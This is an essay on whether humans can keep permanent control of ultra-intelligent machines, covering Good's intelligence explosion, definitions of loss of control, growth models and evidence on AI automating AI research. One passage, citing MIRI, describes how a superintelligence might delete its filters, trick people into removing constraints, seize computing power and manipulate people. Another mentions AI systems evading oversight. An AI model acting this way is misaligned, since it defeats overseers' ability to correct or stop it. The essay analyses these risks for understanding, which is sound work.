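# Will humans always keep control of ultra-intelligent machines? The arguments, and why they are hard to test

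## What does it mean to say that humans will always keep control?

Many people believe that humans will always keep control of the machines they make, however intelligent those machines become. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued against this belief in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He attributed it to "the man in the street", who thinks that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. On this view, a machine made by humans must stay subject to humans, who can step in at any time and change what it does. Wiener rejected this view entirely because he thought machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. He added that people who held it had flatly contradicted an old prediction by Samuel Butler.

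Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made that prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* of 13 June 1863. He applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the steamship far faster than animals or plants had ever changed, and that usefulness to humans shaped their development as natural selection shapes that of living things. He thought people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Some day the machines would hold "the real supremacy", and humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler gave no date for this and allowed for no exceptions. He expected the machines to treat humans kindly, because they would need humans to repair and reproduce them. It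 is hard to tell how seriously he meant all this, since the letter also considers courtship between steam engines.

People who build and study artificial intelligence still disagree about this. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a conference in March 2025 that even when machines are more intelligent than humans, "we're going to be their boss" (Shibu, 2025, *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks how humans could retain power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He told NDTV in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that he finds it extraordinarily difficult to come up with a positive answer.

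### How intelligent is "however intelligent"?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Writers today mostly use the word "superintelligence" to mean much the same thing.

Good's definition concerns only performance, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or working like a brain. But the machine would have to surpass humans at every intellectual activity. Russell told NDTV that AI systems are already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors. Even if he is right, mathematics is only one such activity. Others include persuading people, guessing what an opponent will do next and finding the flaw in a security system. An ultra-intelligent machine would therefore be better than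 any human at the skills a supervisor relies on. It would also be better at designing machines, from which Good inferred an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in machine intelligence as machines design better machines.

The phrase "any man" compares the machine only with individual people, so it leaves open whether thousands of well-organised people with good tools of their own could still keep up with it.

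### What control consists of

Controlling a machine means being able to set what it does, notice when it does something else, and correct or stop it in time.

In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, summarises four ways in which a machine can take an instruction. Under explicit control, the machine takes the words literally. Under implicit control, it adds some common sense, and under aligned control, it also works out what the person meant. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the person in the long run and acts on that. Literal obedience is dangerous because people word their orders badly, but each remedy for bad wording leaves more of the decision to the machine. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues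 follow Yampolskiy in treating full delegation as a loss of control, even though a machine with that much control might serve people very well.

Control requires both noticing a problem and being able to correct it. A truck driver needs to see the road and have working brakes, and even then he may brake too late. An off switch is therefore only part of control, and perhaps the easiest part to supply. Wiener warned that people may not know when to turn off a fast machine until it is too late. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, makes the same point about AI. It warns that containment may not work if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

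Control also differs from alignment, which is the match between what a system pursues and what some party intends it to pursue. Uuk and colleagues argue that perfect alignment is enough for control, because a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable. They add that alignment isn't necessary, because strong enough safety measures might hold a badly aligned system in check. People can therefore expect control to last for two different reasons, either because they trust the machine's aims or because they trust the safety measures around it.

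### Who is in control, and at what level

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the debate never says what control is. They propose that being in control means being able to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then reliably attain them. (They exclude foregone conclusions. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it.) On their account this takes four things:

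- the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, as a heater needs enough power for a blizzard and not only for a mild day;
- subordinate parts whose own goals fit the larger goal well enough.

This wider sense of control focuses on people rather than machines. Humans could keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. They could also lose it without any AI system gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed the courts. The claim that humans will always keep control is about machines, so its truth depends on the narrower sense (setting, noticing, correcting in time). But the wider sense explains why people care about the claim. Chin and colleagues also conclude from it that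 control is always relative to who has it and at what level, which applies to both senses.

Their running example is a delivery company that doesn't decide how its driver steers but does control whether the parcels arrive. If the truck skids off the road, the driver has lost control of it, but the company can send another. If the driver steals the truck and the parcels, the company has lost control of the delivery even though the driver has full control of the truck. Their account of the Titanic shows how a loss of control at one level can lead to a loss at the next. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments and probably reached New York, but the iceberg opened five and the crew lost the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late, and the company could have achieved its highest goal despite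 losing the ship.

On a reasonable reading, the claim that humans will always keep control means that they will keep it at the highest level, where people decide what the machines are for and whether to go on running them. It can't sensibly mean that humans will direct every step of every machine, because they don't do that now and, as Chin and colleagues also argue, no one ever has absolute control. Losses of control at lower levels would therefore count against the claim only if they spread upwards and nobody could halt them.

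The word "humans" needs to be defined with the same care. If a single government commanded perfectly obedient machines, humans would have kept control, even though nearly everybody on Earth had none. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view, which is sensible for studying a particular AI system but leaves out most of the people who have a stake in the answer.

Humans could also lose control in more than one way. In an active loss, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. Uuk and colleagues take this category from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a passive loss, people hand over one important decision after another, because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing it, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Butler's humans lose control passively, tending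 the machines and living comfortably without ever fighting a battle. People could therefore lose control without feeling that it was a disaster.

### A company with an off switch

Suppose that a parcel company builds an AI system to plan its routes. After some years, nobody on the staff can explain why the system chooses its routes or predict which ones it will choose tomorrow. The parcels arrive on time, and the staff can still turn the system off with a switch. Has the company lost control?

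*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". By this definition the company has not lost control, because the switch gives it a clear path. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The company can shut its system down but may no longer be able to modify it reliably. That counts as a loss of control if the "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, but not if it means that all three must be lost.

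Other definitions give a clearer yes. For Uuk and colleagues, developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and this company can't predict its own. Yampolskiy is stricter still. When asked at a forum in Seoul in September 2026 whether humans are in control of today's AI agents, he said they are not, because nobody knows what such a system will do or fully understands how it makes decisions (Viet Nam News, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*, 2026).

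Yampolskiy's standard is strict. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without foreseeing the path of each sheep, and most people would say that the shepherd is in control. The standard is easier to defend for a system that, unlike sheep, could outthink its owners, because understanding the system might be the only way to notice that it was departing from what they wanted before the damage was done. Understanding matters little for parcel delivery, where late deliveries show up the same day.

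Now suppose that the company has dismissed everyone who could plan routes by hand, and would go bankrupt within a week of turning the system off. It is still physically able to use the switch. Butler anticipated this case. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once, and he remarks that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. If control means only the ability to shut a system down, the company still has it, even though using the switch would ruin the company and so the switch gives it very little control in practice.

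So two people can describe the same company correctly and still disagree about whether humans have lost control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found them too varied to produce a common one. It proposes grading losses by how much harm they do and how hard they are to end. The mildest grade is a "deviation" and the worst is a "strict" loss of control, in which the harm is severe and persists. The claim that humans will always keep control is interesting mainly when it means that a strict loss will never happen.

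### Will keep, can keep, cannot lose

People who say that humans will always be in charge may be saying any of several things.

"Humans will keep control" is a forecast, and LeCun's remark is an example. He expects people to design superintelligence slowly and steadily so that its only aim is to carry out the tasks they give it, and he expects this to work. "Humans can keep control if they act well" is a weaker claim, because it allows that they may act badly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seems to assume something like it. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he wrote in November 2026 that people "should always be in control of the future" and that this requirement should constrain AI progress. That is a norm, not a prediction, but it would be a strange norm for someone who thought control was either guaranteed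 or hopeless. "Humans cannot lose control" is the strongest claim. It means that a barrier in logic, physics or the nature of mind prevents humans from losing control, and that no engineering can remove it. Wiener's man in the street holds this view, since he says that the machine *must* stay subject to man.

If humans cannot lose control, then they will keep it, and if they will keep it, then they can. The reverse implications do not hold. Someone may expect humans to keep control without believing that they cannot lose it, just as a careful driver may expect to get home without believing that a crash is impossible. A permanent loss of control would refute both "will keep" and "cannot lose", but a defender of "can keep" could reply that people could have kept control and had acted badly.

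A forecast that humans will "always" keep control has to hold for every future year, so even a small yearly risk matters. If the chance of losing control for good is one in a thousand every year, the chance of still having control after *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, or about 37% after a thousand years and less than 1% after five thousand. Any constant yearly risk above zero eventually brings that chance close to zero. Anyone who believes that humans will always keep control must therefore believe that the risk is zero or that it shrinks quickly enough for the total to stay small. This may be why people who begin with a modest forecast so easily end up talking about what machines could never do.

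The opposing claims also vary in strength. Butler forecasts that humans will lose control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further and concludes that the control problem is not solvable. He rules out completely safe AI but grants that people can make AI safer. Bridges and aircraft aren't completely safe either, so this claim alone sounds modest. He replies that safer is not safe enough when the survival of humanity is at stake. The word "always" lends him some support, because even a small yearly risk of losing control becomes a near certainty over enough time if it doesn't shrink.

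There are four kinds of argument for lasting control. The argument from the maker's intention is that a machine can only carry out what its makers put into it, so its purposes remain theirs. The argument from a special human faculty is that the mind has something (perhaps mathematical insight, will or spirit) that no machine can have or, therefore, overcome. The argument from limits on prediction and computation is that even an ultra-intelligent machine could not foresee or calculate enough to dominate humans. The argument from design and institutions is that people will build machines that accept correction, and will set up laws, inspections and rival machines to keep them that way. The first three, if they succeed, could show that humans cannot lose control, but the fourth could show at most that humans can keep it, or probably will.

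## What does the intelligence explosion argument say about control?

Good's argument that machines will design ever better machines is one of the main reasons for expecting humans to lose control. He made the argument several times and commented on control each time, but many people who quote him leave those comments out.

### What Good said about control

Good broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. In the late 1950s he became interested in the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design an even better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people could hand every problem of science and technology to machines and stop working. Whether this led to a utopia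 or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

Three years later, Good described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than it ever had before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

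By then he wanted an institution as well as an aim. Sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. (Whether humans would control a world government that two machines had agreed on between themselves is another matter.)

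Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultra-intelligent machine early. In its most famous sentence, Good writes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, ends the quotation just before this condition, as does organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

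Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it implies that they would not already know how. This is close to circular, because people could rely on the machine's instructions only if they knew it was docile, and if they could make sure of that, they would hardly need the instructions. Perhaps docility comes in degrees, so that people could get help from a mildly cooperative machine, check that help where they were able to, and use it to build firmer controls. But Good also expected ultra-intelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess, so each machine would have to pass its docility on to the next.

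Good valued an ultra-intelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, but added that the value could be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

Good seems to have become more pessimistic late in life. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, quotes a short third-person biography that Good wrote of himself when he won the Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He added that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people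 are lemmings.

This rests on a single document. Good's friend and former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy, and Barrat thinks that probably nobody else knew it existed. The IEEE Computer Society confirms the award, but not the text. One line in the biography, about man constructing a "deus ex machina" in his own image, comes from the 1965 paper, as one would expect if Good was quoting himself. Virginia Tech, his university, reissued the paper in 2005, and the record of that reprint still has Good's original opening sentence. But reprints normally keep the old wording, so this is only weak evidence against Barrat's account.

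Pendleton's report to Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion is probably true. In the passage, Good doesn't retract his prediction of an explosion, but he gives up the hope that people would manage it. In 1962 he had expected the machines of rival powers to unite, but by 1998 he thought the rivalry would stop anyone from holding back.

### From an explosion to a loss of control

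Good moves very quickly from a clever machine to the last invention. An argument that starts where he does and ends with humans losing control needs five premises:

1. An ultra-intelligent machine is possible.
2. Designing machines is among the things it does better than people.
3. The returns to self-improvement do not fall too fast as the machines get better.
4. Greater intelligence brings power over the less intelligent.
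5. No constraint that people set up earlier still holds once the machines are far ahead.

Premises 1 to 3 imply an intelligence explosion if somebody builds the machine and sets it to work on its own design. Premise 2 follows from Good's definition, but that definition makes premise 1 harder to satisfy, because a machine that beat everybody at everything except designing machines would not count as ultra-intelligent.

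The argument so far includes no claim about control, and an intelligence explosion is consistent with humans staying in control. Intelligence might bring no power, so that the machine proves theorems nobody can follow but has little influence on the world. Or intelligence might bring power, but one early constraint might hold, so that the machine and all its successors keep the aim of serving people.

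Humans could also lose control without an intelligence explosion, since machines that drew ahead slowly over two centuries could end up just as far ahead. Refuting premise 3 therefore refutes this argument but not its conclusion. An explosion would, however, leave people less time to test one set of constraints before the next machine arrives.

The usual argument that intelligence brings power is that it did so for humans. MIRI grants that intelligence may seem weak compared with a gun or a lot of money, but replies that intelligence produced both. It expects a superintelligent machine to break into computer networks, take over their computing power, manipulate people and invent new technology, all faster than people could respond. A sceptic might answer that the comparison with humans shouldn't carry too much weight, because humans rose over many thousands of years, in large populations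 that passed on what they learned, and chimpanzees had neither designed humans nor been able to switch them off. The cleverest people also don't usually run countries. Intelligence on Good's scale would surely give a machine a great deal of power if it were free to act, but it is less clear how much it would give a machine that people had confined from the start.

MIRI argues that rules and filters placed on top of a machine's goals set human designers against a superintelligence. The machine might delete a filter that obstructed its goals, build new machines without it, or trick people into removing it. If designers built the constraint into the goals, the machine would have no motive to remove it, but they would have to define harm exactly. A machine told to prevent human pain could rewire people so that they felt none. MIRI also argues that sealing the machine off from the internet would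 not work for long, because its owners would be tempted to let it out and other laboratories would soon build more.

This argument is strong if people wait to develop constraints until a superintelligence already exists and has different goals from theirs. They might instead start with a machine slightly more intelligent than they are and use it to help constrain the next one. Whether that could work depends largely on deference, a machine's readiness to let humans correct it or switch it off.

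Each of the four kinds of argument for lasting control denies at least one premise of the intelligence explosion argument. According to the argument from the maker's intention, a machine's purposes always remain its maker's, so at least one early constraint holds however clever the machine becomes. People who add that a machine can produce only what someone put into it may also deny that it could design better machines than they can.

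One version of the argument from a special human faculty holds that intellectual work requires the faculty, so an ultra-intelligent machine is impossible. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued roughly this from Gödel's theorem, and Good wrote a reply. In another version, the faculty is more like spirit or will, and a machine without it may not gain power over people, however intelligent it is. A lack of consciousness alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion because, as MIRI points out, an explosion requires only that machines solve problems better than humans do.

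Limits on prediction and computation could lower the returns to self-improvement or keep extra intelligence from turning into power. People who rely on good design and institutions can accept everything up to premise 5, but they expect the constraints to hold.

### How fast is "too fast"?

A simple growth law gives premise 3 a more exact meaning. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best machine, and suppose that machines do all the designing, so that the speed of improvement depends only on *I*:

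dI/dt = I^r

The exponent *r* describes the returns. If *r* is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If *r* is 0.5, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, because further improvements have become harder to find. Start with *I* = 1, and choose the unit of time so that the first machine would double its intelligence in one unit if it kept up its initial pace. When *r* is not 1, the solution is

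I(t) = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

and when *r* is 1, it is e^t.

| r | Intelligence at t = 10 | Course of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | percentage growth keeps slowing |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | percentage growth slows more gently |
| 1 | about 22,000 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | no finite value | diverges at t = 10 |
| 2 | no finite value | diverges at t = 1 |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent. Something the formula leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, must limit growth before the point where the formula diverges. The table also shows that a rough estimate of *r* is of little use near 1. At t = 10, the formula gives about a thousand if *r* is 0.9 and no finite value if *r* is 1.1.

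Some economists use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth that would reach infinity in a finite time, which here requires *r* above 1. Good used it more loosely. With *r* = 0.5 and a time unit of one week, machine intelligence would grow 36-fold in ten weeks, and he would presumably have called that explosive. With a unit of fifty years, the same growth would take five centuries. Control depends on how fast the machines change compared with how long people need to notice and correct a fault, and *r* alone doesn't determine that.

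Growth with *r* = 0.5 also never stops, so a ceiling requires returns to fall faster. If a 10% improvement in one generation led to 5% in the next, then 2.5% and so on, the machines would never get more than about 21% beyond where they started. In 1962, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it probably did not.

### Do the returns hold up?

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, which will lead to AI+ and then to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

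The step from AI to AI+ depends on people building AI by a method they can keep improving. People can keep improving a program, but they can't do much to improve ordinary human reproduction. The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls proportionality, meaning that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. This restates premise 3. He supports it by observing that fairly small differences between human brains seem to produce large differences in what people can design, as between Turing and an ordinary person.

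Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people would choose not to go ahead. Even so, according to MIRI, he gave one by 2100 a probability of more than one half. He also considered confining the machines to a simulated world, but concluded that a perfectly sealed one would be pointless because its makers could learn nothing from it.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that we can learn little about machines many generations beyond humans by comparing two humans. He argues that the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow.

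One reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips at the regular pace took about eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept the general point and note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% larger stock of ideas raises the rate of discovery by much less than 1%. But if better AI, unlike better wheat, supplies more and better researchers, the record of human research measures only part of the effect of new ideas on discovery.

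Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing. Even if AI cut the computing needed for one of them to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Further gains would require AI to improve the other process too.

Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. There must be some, but nothing suggests that the human brain is near them. Good proposed that human brains are no bigger because a larger head might make people top-heavy, a problem machines don't have.

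Finally, Thorstad points out that huge increases in computing have often brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, computing power has grown exponentially while ratings have grown roughly linearly. But whether that gain is modest depends on the scale. On the standard chess scale, every 400 points multiply a player's odds by about ten, so as one player's rating rises steadily, the weaker player's chances shrink exponentially. Someone trying to keep control of a machine would care about those chances rather than the rating.

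The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection, based on history, in *Fund UberTool?*. He argued that tools that help improve one another can set off a burst of progress, but that such bursts usually end quickly. In all of human history, he wrote, no more than three substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Those few cases still show that growth rates can jump.

These objections count most against the claim that growth will keep accelerating for a long time, and less against the claim that machines will eventually far surpass people, which only requires that growth not stop too soon. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who says that humans will *always* keep control.

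### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Cunningham is an economist at METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He and his eight co-authors reject the word "unquestionably" in Good's argument. They say diminishing returns or a bottleneck might prevent an explosion even if AI could do all AI research. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if human labour, computing and other outside inputs did not grow.

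Their basic model follows the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little computing it takes to train a system to a given level. Better algorithms affect the next discoveries directly, usually by making them harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

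direct effect + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

The left-hand side plays the role of *r* in the growth law. Growth gradually dies out if this value is below 1, stays exponential if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research is 1. Data from past models suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. On these figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

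The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% a point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% a point.

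The threshold is uncertain too. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. The economists also list an estimate for the whole process, which is tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The true threshold could also be higher than calculated, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the calculation gives some reason to think that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, but not a very strong one. Cunningham and colleagues think that the return to capability has been rising.

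More direct measures also show AI doing more of the work. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In September Anthropic published an index in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

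Yet Anthropic's system card, its published assessment of a model, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

The parts of AI research that AI takes over first may also be the easiest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, it may fill many baskets at first and then stop being much use. Limited computing power could also be an obstacle, because some better algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capabilities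 stagnate if computing power stops growing, however good the algorithms become. Politics might also slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists wrote that they did not find the evidence overwhelming for any of the technical obstacles, such as a shortage of data or computing, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasts vary widely. In 2025 METR asked forecasters whether the growth of effective computing (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple its pace by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave it 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its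 own successor by the end of 2028. A paper by 22 researchers, which appeared on 28 September 2026, mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, and that securing and monitoring AI systems would then matter much more. Part of the reason, as Cunningham and colleagues also argue, is that sudden gains in capability leave less time to put safeguards in place. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop with a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. A long delay could give people a chance to inspect one system before it helps build the next.

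An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that a near-term acceleration is more likely in work whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and software, than in everything people do. A machine that excelled only at such work would not be ultra-intelligent in Good's sense. But many of the constraints on AI systems are software, so even a narrow acceleration could make machines much better at getting around them.

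## Can a machine do more than its makers put into it?

Wiener's man in the street expects people to keep control of machines because he thinks a machine can produce only what someone put into it. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would only give people more capable machines that they still control. Although Wiener treated this idea as a layman's mistake, it is older than the electronic computer, and some computer experts have held it.

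### Lovelace's engine and Turing's surprises

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. She added notes that were longer than the article. In the last of them she warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. It had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. (She didn't think this made it a mere calculator. In another note she suggested that it might compose music, if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form.)

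Lovelace was writing about originality, not control. A machine might be hard to stop even if it never originates anything, and it might also produce original ideas while following every instruction.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the engine she knew, and had not shown that no machine could ever think for itself. One version of her objection is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise was his own doing and no credit to the machine. But he thought the claim that machines cannot surprise us falsely assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A person can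 learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without finding out whether White can force a win.

Turing also proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it. He thought its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge likewise argued in 1955 that programs might make good decisions even if their programmers did not adequately understand those decisions.

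### Wiener's argument from speed

Wiener conceded to the man in the street that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But understanding it might take them much longer than the machine takes to act, perhaps even generations. People could still criticise the machine in theory, but their criticism might have no effect until "long after it is relevant". This argument requires the machine only to be faster than its makers, not more intelligent.

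Wiener argued that when a machine learns, its designer loses an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. Its opponents soon find it rigid. A learning machine also reviews past games and works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. It then plays with the new weights, so old tricks may stop working against it.

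Wiener compared the designer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body. Similarly, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they can't interfere with in time had better be quite sure that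 the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

None of these machines disobeys anyone. The factory makes bottles because its owner told it to. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an article that Wiener drafted for The New York Times in 1949, where he already predicted that machines would do what people ask for rather than what they ought to ask for. So he could accept that a machine only carries out instructions and still expect a disaster.

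He thought the human brain was still far better than any machine at the higher levels of planning, and that it would remain better at some level for a long time. He didn't claim that people had already lost control in general.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Samuel had written the best-known learning program of the day, which played checkers (draughts), and Wiener had used IBM's checkers machines as his main example.

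Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* prints the core of the reply. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote, and it has no will. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless it malfunctions, a machine puts out nothing that people have not put in.
2. Any intentions it seems to have are therefore those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified.
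3. The machine cannot do anything more advanced, such as changing its own rules, until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
4. It therefore never acquires a will of its own.

Samuel's own example was a thermostat, which people should set to the temperature they want. Once they have, they can go to sleep without worrying that the furnace will prefer a different one.

Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel expected programs to rewrite their own rules and one machine to design and build a more powerful one. Good based his idea of an intelligence explosion on this ability. But Samuel insisted that people would first have to show the machine how to do this, which would require them to understand even more than they had before. He concluded that man, as the originator, would necessarily remain on top.

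The reply reassured people. Freethink reproduces a newspaper headline reporting that IBM's experts saw electronic brains as no threat to man's world. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

### The program that beat its programmer

Samuel's checkers program is a good test of the argument, because he knew exactly what he had put into it.

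The program looked a few moves ahead. It listed its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on. It then scored the position at the end of each sequence with a weighted sum of features, and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. It could not search every sequence to the end of the game, because checkers has roughly 500 billion billion possible positions.

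*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes two ways in which the program learned. One was rote learning, in which the program stored the positions it met and the scores it had worked out for them. When a stored position turned up at the end of a later search, its score already reflected an earlier search, so the program was in effect looking further ahead. After saving about 53,000 positions, it played like a better-than-average novice. It was good at openings and endings but tended to drift in the middle of the game, because its scores didn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one. Samuel fixed this by taking a little off the score for every extra move.

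The other method was generalisation, in which the program changed the weights themselves. Two versions of the program played each other. Version A adjusted its weights after every move, while version B kept the same weights for the whole game. If A won, B took over A's weights. If not, A's weights were changed more or less arbitrarily and the two played on. The program trained this way was good in the middle game but weak in the opening and the endgame, and strong amateurs called it "tricky but beatable".

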